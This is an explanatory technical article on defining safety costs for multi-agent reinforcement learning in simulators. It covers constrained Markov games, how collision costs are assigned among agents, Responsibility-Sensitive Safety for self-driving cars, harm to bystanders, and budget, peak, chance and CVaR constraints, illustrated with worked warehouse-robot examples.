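# Defining safety for multiple reinforcement learning agents and encoding it in simulators

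## Background on learning agents, simulators and costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents, such as warehouse robots or cars at a junction, in one environment. Engineers usually train them in a simulator, where crashes cause no real damage. The simulator therefore needs a definition of a crash, and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning largely consists of writing that definition, training agents to avoid crashes, and checking that they do.

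### How one agent learns

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe learning as a loop. The agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then computes its next state and a reward, a single number. The agent uses these to update its policy, the rule it follows to choose an action from what it observes. An episode is a sequence of these steps from a starting state to an end point or a step limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Researchers often discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards weigh less. The agent's objective is to maximize its expected return, which may mean passing up a reward now for a better one later.

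The policy usually starts random. In most current systems it is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights based on experience, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment.

Delayed rewards make it hard for an agent to learn which actions were good. A chess-playing agent that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end, cannot tell from the result which of its moves led to it. Actor-critic methods help with this by training two components together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic. The critic learns to estimate the return that follows from a given state or action, and the actor shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly.

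### What changes when several agents learn

With several agents, the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions at one time step. The agents normally choose at the same time, so none can see the others' actions before choosing its own. Lloyd Shapley introduced the standard model in 1953 as stochastic games, which most of the field now calls Markov games.

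The main new difficulty is that each agent's surroundings change as the other agents learn. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If player A always plays rock, player B does best to always play paper. Once A learns to play something else, paper is no longer B's best reply, even though the rules are the same. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that most of what researchers know about a single learner no longer holds when two or more agents share an environment and all adapt at once. This affects safety because an agent that has learned how close it may pass to a neighbour learned it under the neighbour's old policy, and that distance may no longer be safe when the policy changes.

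A second difficulty is that a shared reward can credit one agent for another's success. Suppose two agents collect resources on a grid and each resource earns the team one point. Agent A walks away from a resource it sees while agent B picks one up elsewhere. The team's reward is positive, so A's learning algorithm may reinforce walking away. The same problem arises when the agents share a measure of harm instead of success. Learning also gets harder because the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has ten actions, two agents have 100 joint actions and six have a million.

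### Centralised training with decentralised execution

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use the full state of the world and the actions of every agent during training. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, calls this the most dominant coordination model in current research.

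In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), Amato traces this approach to 1950s work on team decisions and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it. He uses the term broadly, to cover any information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack when they act. In the usual actor-critic version, a central critic estimates the value of the whole team's joint action, and each agent has its own actor that learns from that critic. Only the actors are needed after training. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that centralized training typically takes place in a simulator, where the full state is available.

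One alternative is for a single controller to choose every agent's actions during execution as well, but this requires fast, reliable communication, and the number of joint actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other is for each agent to learn by itself. This requires no central training phase, but each agent must adapt to the others' changing behaviour without help.

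Acting on partial information remains difficult even with central training. A central critic can have information about two robots converging on a blind corner when neither robot's sensors detect the other, but each robot's policy must still avoid a collision using only what that robot observes. According to Amato, in the worst case, finding an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem when the state is fully visible, but the finite-horizon problem for a team whose members act on separate partial observations is NEXP-complete, in essence doubly exponential.

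### Why the simulator emits a cost beside the reward

A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that a simulator emits when something unsafe happens. Designers can also discourage collisions by subtracting points from the reward, but a fixed penalty may not be enough. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer would do better to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure adjust the fine until the car meets it. This requires the simulator to report collisions as a cost, separately from the money earned.

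*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper that introduced the suite, makes a more careful case against fixed penalties. It argues that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. It also objects that a fixed penalty doesn't keep the agent safe while it is still learning, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. The first objection applies in any setting, but the second matters less in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt.

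The penalty is even harder to choose when accidents are rare. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, gives a small example in which a risky action earns extra reward but has a low probability ε of breaking a rule, which carries a penalty of M. The expected penalty is only εM, so the risky action scores higher whenever its extra reward exceeds that amount. Raising M eventually reverses the ranking, but the occasional enormous penalty then outweighs the rest of the reward signal and makes training numerically unstable. *SARC* does not claim that no reward function could represent a constraint, and its example does not show that.

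Critics reply that designers who cannot write a reward that captures what they want may do no better with a cost function. Ray and colleagues concede that somebody still has to specify the cost, but answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also offer the plausible conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks than rewards do. A rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. The more modest argument for a separate cost seems stronger. A penalised return of 35 may come from a slow run without collisions or a fast run with one, and a designer who has only that number cannot tell which.

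### The constrained Markov game

The formal model began with a single agent. Eitan Altman's book of 1999 on constrained Markov decision processes set out the theory of an agent that maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. Altman and Adam Shwartz carried the idea over to several players in 2000, and Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL*, credit them and later work by Altman for the constrained Markov game. The version below is for a team with one shared reward and one shared cost, and it follows *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on dividing joint constraints among agents:

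- *N* is the number of agents, and *i* stands for any one of them.
- *S* is the set of states, and *s* is one state.
- *A* = *A*₁ × … × *A*_N is the set of joint actions. Agent *i* contributes an action from its own set *A*ᵢ, and **a** is the joint action that results.
- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ after joint action **a** in state *s*.
- ρ₀ is the probability distribution of the starting state.
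- *r*(*s*, **a**) is the task reward, the same for the whole team.
- γ is the discount factor.
- *c*(*s*, **a**) is the cost. It is never negative.
- *d* is the budget, the largest expected total cost that the constraint allows in an episode.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ that gives the probability of each of its actions, given its own observation. The joint policy π is the product of these, since the agents draw their actions separately. The team's problem is then to

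maximise E[Σ γ^t *r*(*s*_t, **a**_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t *c*(*s*_t, **a**_t)] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over episodes played with π, and each sum runs over the time steps of an episode. Discounting affects what *d* means. With γ = 0.99, one unit of cost at step 40 enters the sum as about 0.67, so a budget of 1 no longer corresponds to one unsafe step.

Other papers assign costs differently. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later suite of safety tasks that includes multi-agent ones, gives each agent its own list of costs and thresholds, and each cost depends only on the state and that agent's action. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) also gives each agent separate costs, combined with a shared reward. Separate costs work well for a speed limit, which each robot keeps or breaks by itself, but less well for a collision, which depends on both robots'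 actions and would be counted twice, once for each robot.

The best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, attribute this result to Altman and mention it for problems with several constraints. A two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that one constraint is enough. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. Being on the right scores 1 on both the reward and a second quantity, which must average at least 0. Moving from left to right scores 1 on the reward and −1 on the second quantity, and staying on the left scores 0 on both. If the agent has a three-in-four chance of starting on the left, always moving breaks the constraint, and never moving gives an average reward of 0.25. Moving on one in three of the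 starts on the left just meets the constraint and gives an average reward of 0.5.

With a single reward, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any other. Adding the constraint to the reward as a penalty therefore cannot make the randomised policy the only optimal one, even with the ideal weight.

### Two robots and one passage

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Two warehouse robots stand at opposite ends of a passage one robot wide, and each must deliver a load to the other end. An episode lasts 100 steps. The undiscounted return is 100 minus the number of steps the robots need to finish both deliveries. The cost is 1 for each step in which the robots are in contact, counted once for the team. The team can choose from three joint policies.

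| Joint policy | Steps to finish | Return | Episodes with contact | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 60 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Yield | 60 | 40 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Stay | never finishes | 0 | none | 0 |

Under Race, both robots head for the passage at once. Under Yield, one waits until the other is through, and under Stay, neither moves. Contact lasts five steps and has a cost of 5, so a 10% chance of contact gives an expected cost of 0.5, and a 0.1% chance gives 0.005. The 0.5 for Race is an average over episodes, of which nine in ten have a cost of 0 and one in ten has a cost of 5.

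The team would maximize reward by racing and minimize cost by never leaving its starting positions, which is perfectly safe but useless. Any budget between 0.005 and 0.5 rules out always using Race but allows it occasionally. Because the two robots have separate policies, they will sometimes disagree about whether to race in a given episode if each chooses at random. Learning can also cause mismatches. A robot whose partner has always held back does best to drive straight in, and it keeps doing so for a while after the partner stops holding back.

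The designer of this warehouse still has most of the decisions to make. Contact between the robots is one harm, but a worker in the passage could also be hurt, and the designer must decide which robot is responsible for avoiding these harms. The designer must also choose *d* or forbid contact altogether. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a loose cost function may leave agents unsafe, while a bound of zero can ruin the return. The simulator needs code that turns positions and forces into a cost at every step and detects even light scrapes. Training has to make the team give up Race's extra 20 points, whether through a fixed penalty, a multiplier that adjusts itself or a hard limit on each update. The designer may prefer to add a component that blocks dangerous joint moves before the robots carry them out. Because the two robots receive a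 single cost, the designer must decide how to divide it between them. The designer must also work out how to keep the safety feedback accurate when holding back reduces the team's reward and contacts become rare, and how many test episodes provide enough evidence that a trained team yields.

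## Deciding whose harm counts and who must prevent it

A designer can record a single contact between two warehouse robots as a cost to one robot, to each robot, or to the team. This choice determines which joint policies count as safe and which robots have a reason to behave differently.

### Individual, shared and worst-agent costs

Write *c*ᵢ for the cost of agent *i* and *d*ᵢ for its budget. With individual costs, a joint policy is safe if

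E[Σ γ^t *c*ᵢ(*s*_t, **a**_t)] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every agent *i*.

A shared cost gives the whole team one cost *c* and one budget *d*, as in the constrained Markov game described earlier.

With a worst-agent cost, the simulator reports only the highest individual cost at each step:

E[Σ γ^t maxᵢ *c*ᵢ(*s*_t, **a**_t)] ≤ *d*.

Individual costs suit rules such as a speed limit. The designer can set a tighter budget for a robot that carries glass and see at once which agent is over its limit, and one robot's caution cannot make up for another's recklessness. Agents with separate constraints can still work as a team. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) treats cooperating agents with individual safety constraints as players of an identical-interest game, in which all players try to maximize the same total reward.

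A shared cost suits harms that arise only from the agents' combined behavior. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives the example of buildings that control their own energy use but share the capacity of one grid. No building overloads the grid alone, and dividing the capacity in advance would waste whatever a building leaves unused from its share. However, a single agent may use up the whole budget, and the total does not show which agents should cut back.

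A worst-agent cost is useful because averages can hide harm to individual people or machines. If one robot in a fleet of ten has a cost of 5 and the others have none, the mean is only 0.5. The result also depends on where the formula takes the maximum. Suppose each of two robots scrapes a wall for an average of 0.3 steps per episode, never at the same time. The maximum of their expected totals is 0.3, which meets a budget of 0.5. Taking the maximum at every step instead gives an expected total of 0.6, which exceeds the budget, because it counts every step in which at least one robot is scraping. Limiting the largest expected total to *d* is the same as giving every agent its own budget of *d*.

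*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) uses the same idea with margins, signed numbers that are negative when a state is unsafe. It merges several safety requirements into one by taking the smallest margin, *h*(*s*) = min{*h*₁(*s*), *h*₂(*s*), …}, and requires it to stay at or above zero in every state. If each *h*ᵢ belongs to one agent, this protects the agent with the smallest margin. Taking the minimum also discards information, since a robot 3 cm from a wall has no effect on the result while another is 2 cm away.

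### Counting one collision twice

When a cost involves two agents, the designer can easily change the meaning of a budget by accident. Race, in which both warehouse robots head for the passage at once, has an expected cost of 0.5 when each step of contact counts once. If the designer instead counts each step once for each robot and adds the two costs together, the expected cost doubles to 1, even though the robots behave exactly as before.

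| How the simulator charges contact | Expected cost of Race | Does a budget of 0.8 allow Race every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Once, to the team | 0.5 | Yes |
| To both robots, then summed | 1.0 | No |
| To both robots, with a budget of 0.8 each | 0.5 each | Yes |
| To both robots, keeping the higher cost at each step | 0.5 | Yes |

The error grows with the number of robots involved. If three robots all touch one another, there are three contacts between pairs, but counting each contact for both robots gives six. A budget chosen for two robots will therefore be stricter for three, even if each pair touches no more often than before.

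Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, trained three agents to reach targets without colliding. They gave each agent two constraints, one for each of the others, making six in total. They noted that A hitting B implies B hitting A, but kept all six for generality. The duplicates do no harm when the constraints are hard limits, because forbidding a collision twice is the same as forbidding it once. But their preferred method allows violations and penalizes them, adding up the violations of all six constraints and multiplying the sum by a weight of 1,000, so the penalty for each collision is roughly doubled. This probably made little difference with so high a weight, but it would matter to anyone who chose the weight to reflect the damage done by one crash.

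### Two cars at a junction

Definitions also differ, less visibly, in which actions a cost may depend on. In the formulas above, *c*ᵢ depends on the joint action **a**. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, agent *i*'s cost, *c*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ), depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so other agents can raise it only by changing later states.

Two cars wait at opposite sides of an unmarked junction. Each may lawfully enter, neither driver expects the other to, and they collide. The cost at this step should be 1 if both go and 0 otherwise. Own-action costs cannot represent this, because each car's cost depends only on its own action. Car 1 does nothing wrong by going while car 2 waits, so its cost for going must be 0, and it must stay 0 when car 2 also goes. The same holds for car 2, so the collision is also assigned a cost of 0.

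A joint-action cost, such as the one in *SafeDiSTL*, avoids this difficulty. It sets *c*(*s*, go, go) = 1 and gives the other three combinations a cost of 0, so the simulator assigns the cost of the crash to the step when both cars choose to go.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* mentions nearly the same junction as an example of agents that are each safe on their own but dangerous together. It defends own-action costs on the ground that an action has only a local effect at first and harms others later, as when a car runs a red light and disrupts traffic, creating hazards for others soon afterwards. An own-action cost can register the junction crash in the same way, because the next state contains two wrecked cars and the simulator can assign a cost to that state whatever the cars do next. This works only if there is a next step. Many simulators end the episode at a crash, and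 if the code assigns costs only to states in which the agents choose their actions, the crash receives no cost.

Learning is also harder because an agent estimates the harm its own action will cause by averaging over what the others currently do. If each car now waits nine times in ten, going leads to a crash only one time in ten, and that rate may be acceptable for both cars. If both then switch to always going, they crash every time. The paper proves a bound on this kind of error that depends on how much the agents' policies change in one update, so its algorithm keeps the updates small.

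The paper's benchmark does not quite fit its definition. In one task, several agents each control some of the legs of a single robot, and the simulator assigns a cost of 1 if the robot's torso is less than 1.8 metres from a wall at the *next* step. All the legs move the torso, so the cost depends on the joint action. This works better for collisions and does not weaken the paper's experiments. But someone who writes a new simulator from the formal definition alone could fail to penalise crashes that the benchmark would penalise.

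### What safety means when interests conflict

The agents discussed so far share a goal. Cars from rival taxi firms have different goals, and no single joint policy is best for all of them. Game theory usually handles such cases with a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Constraints complicate this because they forbid some of the changes an agent might make.

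According to *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025), Gérard Debreu introduced constrained games in 1952, shortly after John Nash's work on unconstrained ones. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy in its own feasible set. If each agent's constraint depends only on its own behaviour, as with a speed limit, that set is fixed. If the constraint depends on everyone's behaviour, one agent's choices limit what the others may do, and the equilibrium is usually called a generalized Nash equilibrium. The terms overlap, and Ding and colleagues use "constrained Nash equilibrium" for a generalized Nash equilibrium in a Markov game.

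With *J*ᵢ for agent *i*'s expected return and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the other agents, a joint policy π\* is a generalized Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the constraints and

*J*ᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) ≤ *J*ᵢ(π\*)

for every agent *i* and every policy πᵢ that would still satisfy the constraints if the others kept to π\*₋ᵢ.

Such an equilibrium can be safe and still be a poor outcome for everyone. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team earns 10 if the loaded robot goes first, 6 if the empty one does, and 0 if both wait. When the empty robot goes first, the two would collide if the loaded robot went too, and the team would earn 0 if the empty robot waited instead. Neither robot can improve on 6 by changing its action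 alone, so the team is in equilibrium, and it can reach 10 only if both change together. Li and Azizan, whose agents share one reward, accept this limitation and aim for what they call person-by-person optimality, because searching over joint actions takes too much computation as the team grows.

The ambiguity also extends beyond yes-or-no choices. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a class of convex games, changing how heavily each agent is penalized for a shared cost moves the equilibrium smoothly. Every constraint that was at its budget stays there, but the agents' combined return can rise or fall. The budget sets how much harm is allowed, but not which agents must give way to stay within it. Algorithms can divide that burden among the agents, but somebody still has to choose the objective.

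None of these equilibria guarantees safety if another agent deviates. The definition covers only deviations that respect the constraints, so it guarantees only that an agent cannot gain by deviating within them. An agent that ignores the constraints may well gain. At the junction, "car 1 goes, car 2 waits" is an equilibrium, but if car 2 goes anyway, the cars crash even though car 1 followed the equilibrium. In Li and Azizan's method, the actions that are safe for one agent depend on what the others do at the same moment. They warn that an agent that pursues reward too aggressively during training can leave the others with no safe action.

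The problem is clearer in two-player zero-sum games, because each player gains what the other loses. In an ordinary zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. Ding and colleagues add a single budget for the sum of the two players' costs, so the guarantee holds only against opponents that keep the sum within budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the players use 4 and 6 in equilibrium. If the second player raises its cost to 9, the total becomes 13, and the first player must cut its own cost from 4 to 1 for the pair to comply, even though it changed nothing.

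Ding and colleagues note that their model also allows a separate limit for each player. Each player in their game moves through its own states, and its cost depends only on its own state and action, so a separate limit would hold whatever the opponent did. For the same reason, their game cannot represent a collision, because the sum of the two players' costs has the defect already seen at the junction. The model suits rivals who draw on one fuel supply better than rivals who share a road. Their learning algorithm's total violation over *T* episodes grows no faster than about √*T*, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. However, the total lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it.

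A published equilibrium may also give a weaker guarantee against collisions than its name suggests. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) encodes collision avoidance as a shared constraint on the agents' *expected* trajectories, so two drones whose average paths stay apart can still collide when wind pushes them off those paths.

A designer could ask for more, namely that agent *i*'s cost stay within budget whatever the others do:

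E[Σ γ^t *c*ᵢ(*s*_t, **a**_t)] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every possible π₋ᵢ.

This is reasonable for a speed limit. For collisions it usually rules out moving at all.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make that last point with a car on a busy motorway that has other cars on all sides. Nothing it does can stop one of them from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. The authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a weaker aim: a self-driving car should never *cause* a crash, and should make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. They called the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

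- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Let *v*_r and *v*_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ the rear car's response time, *a* the most it may accelerate during that time, *b*_min the least it will brake afterwards, and *b*_max the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The safe distance is

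*v*_r τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v*_r + *a*τ)² / (2*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels in the worst case before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 m/s², the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would have to keep 81.5 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should fix these numbers, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. The IEEE, an engineering association, has since issued a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, which *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites.

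Once the distance becomes unsafe, each car has a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during its response time, and must then brake by at least *b*_min until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b*_max. A car that fails to make its proper response is responsible for any crash that follows. The proof that compliance prevents crashes is by induction. The two cars start at a safe distance, the distance must become unsafe before they can crash, and the proper responses make it safe again before they touch.

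This can resolve the difficulty with own-action costs. A proper response restricts only a car's own acceleration, given a state that records when the danger began. A simulator can therefore assign a cost to car *i* whenever it breaks its own rule, without checking what the other cars are doing at that moment. If no car ever incurs a cost, no two cars collide. At a junction, the distance is safe if every car without priority (both cars, if neither has it) can still stop before entering the other's path. If two cars that can see each other collide, at least one broke the rules, even if both entered the junction lawfully.

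*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that an RSS proof holds only if other road users also follow the rules, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still applies the rules to all vehicles. This dependence is a serious weakness on public roads but a smaller one in a simulator where every car is a trained agent, because the designer can check whether the agents comply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof that the model prevents collisions, though only for movement along the lane.

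Other critics find RSS hard to use for anything besides checking. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) says that many systems only use it to check a finished plan, because it is difficult to build into planning. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS's distances as intentionally conservative, which it considers right for guarantees on the road but unhelpful for finding difficult test situations. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A fleet trained with one country's parameters may therefore drive too timidly or too aggressively in another.

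George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, raise the more basic objection that RSS assigns responsibility by rule-breaking, without explicitly determining who caused the outcome. A case in the original RSS paper supports them. A car follows another at a proper distance, the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader would keep a safe distance from anything ahead, and the leader, which failed to do so, was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody is clearly responsible. A cost assigned only to the responsible party in a crash would therefore be assigned to nobody here, while a plain collision cost would record the crash.

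The same gap appears with pedestrians. If someone steps off the kerb against a red light when a car is too close to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible. That may be fair in court, but if a simulator penalised cars only for collisions that were their fault, they would receive no penalty for the pedestrian's death and would have no incentive to slow down near a crowded kerb. The simulator therefore needs separate penalties for fault and injury.

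### Harm to people outside the game

The rules of RSS include pedestrians, but in many multi-agent tasks only the agents have a cost or a reward, and harm to anyone else is not counted. Cao and colleagues, for example, measure social welfare as a weighted sum of the agents' own returns. This measure would favour letting the urgent package through their corridor even if a cleaner had to jump out of the way. Kushwaha and colleagues point to two sets of test tasks, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, that check for unwanted side effects, but such tests find only the harms their designers thought to include.

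The obvious fix is to include the bystander in the simulator and add a cost for hitting them. This cost should have its own budget. If contact with a worker and contact between robots share a budget of 0.5, a team whose robots rarely touch each other can hit the worker more often without exceeding it.

Contact is not the only harm, either. George and colleagues describe a robot that makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, so that the pedestrian has to slow down. Nobody touches anybody, and a contact cost would be 0. Their measure instead asks how many of the pedestrian's options the robot took away. Let *V* be the volume of actions (here, accelerations of different strengths and directions) that the pedestrian could take without a collision. The robot's causal responsibility is

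(*V* if the robot had moved as expected − *V* given what it did) / (*V* if the robot had moved as expected),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, and limits of −1 and 1. If the pedestrian would have had 50 units of safe actions and the U-turn leaves 30, the result is 0.4. A result of 1 means that the robot left no safe action, and a negative result means that it made room.

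A designer could penalize robots for this quantity directly. The weak point is that someone must define the "expected" move, which could mean continuing at the same speed, following a model of polite walking, or following RSS. A robot that makes the expected move scores zero, however little room it leaves. If people in a warehouse are expected to stand aside while the robots keep going, robots that do so will incur no penalty.

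The simulated bystander's behaviour matters as much as the cost function. If the programmer writes a worker who always steps aside in time, the robots will never touch anyone, and they will learn to drive straight at people. Counting the worker's lost time or lost options as a cost would expose this in training, as would simulating a worker who sometimes fails to notice the robots.

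## Choosing how strict the safety requirement is

Once the simulator has a cost, the designer must set a limit on it. The designer first decides what to measure within an episode, such as the total cost or the highest cost at any step, and then how to combine the results across episodes, since the same policy may crash in some and not in others. The limit can apply to the average over all episodes, the average over the worst episodes, or the share of episodes that go wrong, or the designer can allow no bad episodes.

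### A budget on the total cost

The constrained Markov game limits the expected total cost. Without discounting, the requirement is

E[Σ *c*(*s*_t, **a**_t)] ≤ *d*.

A limit on expected cost suits harm that adds up and can be repaired with money, such as wheel wear, where ten scrapes are about ten times as bad as one. It suits crashes less well. With a budget of 1, the two warehouse robots may always use Race, because its expected cost is only 0.5, even though they collide in one episode in ten.

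*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this definition to its similarity to the return. Both are expected sums over an episode. If they share a discount factor, subtracting a multiple of the cost from each step's reward is equivalent to subtracting that multiple of the total cost from the return, so an ordinary learning algorithm needs few changes.

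A limit on average damage can allow large differences between episodes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and right, which brings neither and ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, about one episode in six has no damage and about one in six has ten units or more. The first policy also meets the limit on expected damage, but the learner has no reason to prefer it because both earn the same average reward.

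A designer who dislikes this spread can apply the budget to each episode instead of to the average. Race and Yield both meet a per-episode budget of 5, because contact lasts five steps. Both fail any smaller budget, no matter how rarely Yield's robots touch.

### A limit on the peak cost

A peak limit considers only the worst step of each episode:

E[max_t *c*(*s*_t, **a**_t)] ≤ *d*.

A peak limit suits cases where the worst moment determines the damage, as with a casing that cracks above a certain force. The warehouse simulator emits 1 for any contact, so the peak is 1 in an episode with contact and 0 otherwise. The expected peak is therefore the chance of contact, which is 0.1 for Race and 0.001 for Yield. A peak limit becomes more informative if the simulator grades contacts, for example by force or by how far two outlines overlap.

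*SafeDiSTL* turns the peak into a sum that a learning algorithm can handle. At each step, the simulator outputs a cost equal to the amount by which the current violation exceeds the worst one so far, or zero if it doesn't. If two outlines overlap by 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm at successive steps, the costs are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the peak of 6. The drawback is that after one bad collision, milder ones, like the 3 cm overlap here, add no cost. Because the cost of a state depends on what happened earlier, *SafeDiSTL* gives its critics the worst violation so far as an extra input during training.

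### A limit on the chance of any violation

A chance limit counts episodes that contain at least one unsafe state:

P(some *s*_t is unsafe) ≤ δ.

This works best when the first failure matters much more than later ones. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a spacecraft crashing while docking and a legged robot falling over. With δ = 1%, the warehouse team may use Yield in every episode, since it leads to contact in only 0.1% of them, but may not use Race in every episode, since it leads to contact in 10%. The team could still use Race in one episode in eleven and Yield in the rest. Each episode with contact counts the same, regardless of how long or forceful the contact is.

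The designer must say what period the percentage covers. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026), which plans for large groups, applies a separate limit at each time step to the probability that too many agents are in an unsafe region. A low risk per step can still add up to a high risk per episode. If a team has an independent 1% chance of contact at each of 100 steps, about 63% of its episodes will contain a contact.

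A budget can guarantee a chance limit, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain contact. This budget is stricter than necessary, though, because a team whose agents touch in 0.5% of episodes, for five steps each time, meets the 1% limit but exceeds the budget with an expected cost of 0.025.

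Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly stress that the two requirements are not equivalent, but Kushwaha and colleagues write that a cost of 1 on entering a failure state makes the expected cost essentially the probability of failure. Both are right, because the second claim covers the special case in which an episode can incur that cost only once and nothing is discounted. A simulator that assigns a cost only to the first contact thus turns a limit on the probability of contact into an ordinary cost budget. This can make training harder. When Mestres and colleagues trained robots on a single pass-or-fail result for each episode, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They instead used a cost at every step, with a small additional cost for states near the edge of the safe region.

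A chance limit also gives the team no reason to avoid a second collision, because the episode already counts as a failure after the first. The best policy may therefore act differently before and after a collision, even when the robots are in the same positions. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) handles this by letting the policy use information about the episode so far as well as the current state.

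### A limit on the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst episodes. Write *C* for the total cost of an episode and *q*(*u*) for its quantile, the lowest cost that at least a share *u* of episodes do not exceed. For the worst share α, the requirement is

CVaR_α(*C*) = (1/α) ∫ *q*(*u*) d*u* ≤ *d*, with the integral running from 1 − α to 1.

With α = 100%, this measure is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the cost of the worst possible episode. It suits rare events whose severity varies, because a chance limit counts a scrape the same as a crushed robot. All of the worst 1% of episodes under Race include a contact, so their mean cost is 5, while only a tenth of those under Yield do, for a mean of 0.5. A limit of 1 therefore allows Yield but rules out Race.

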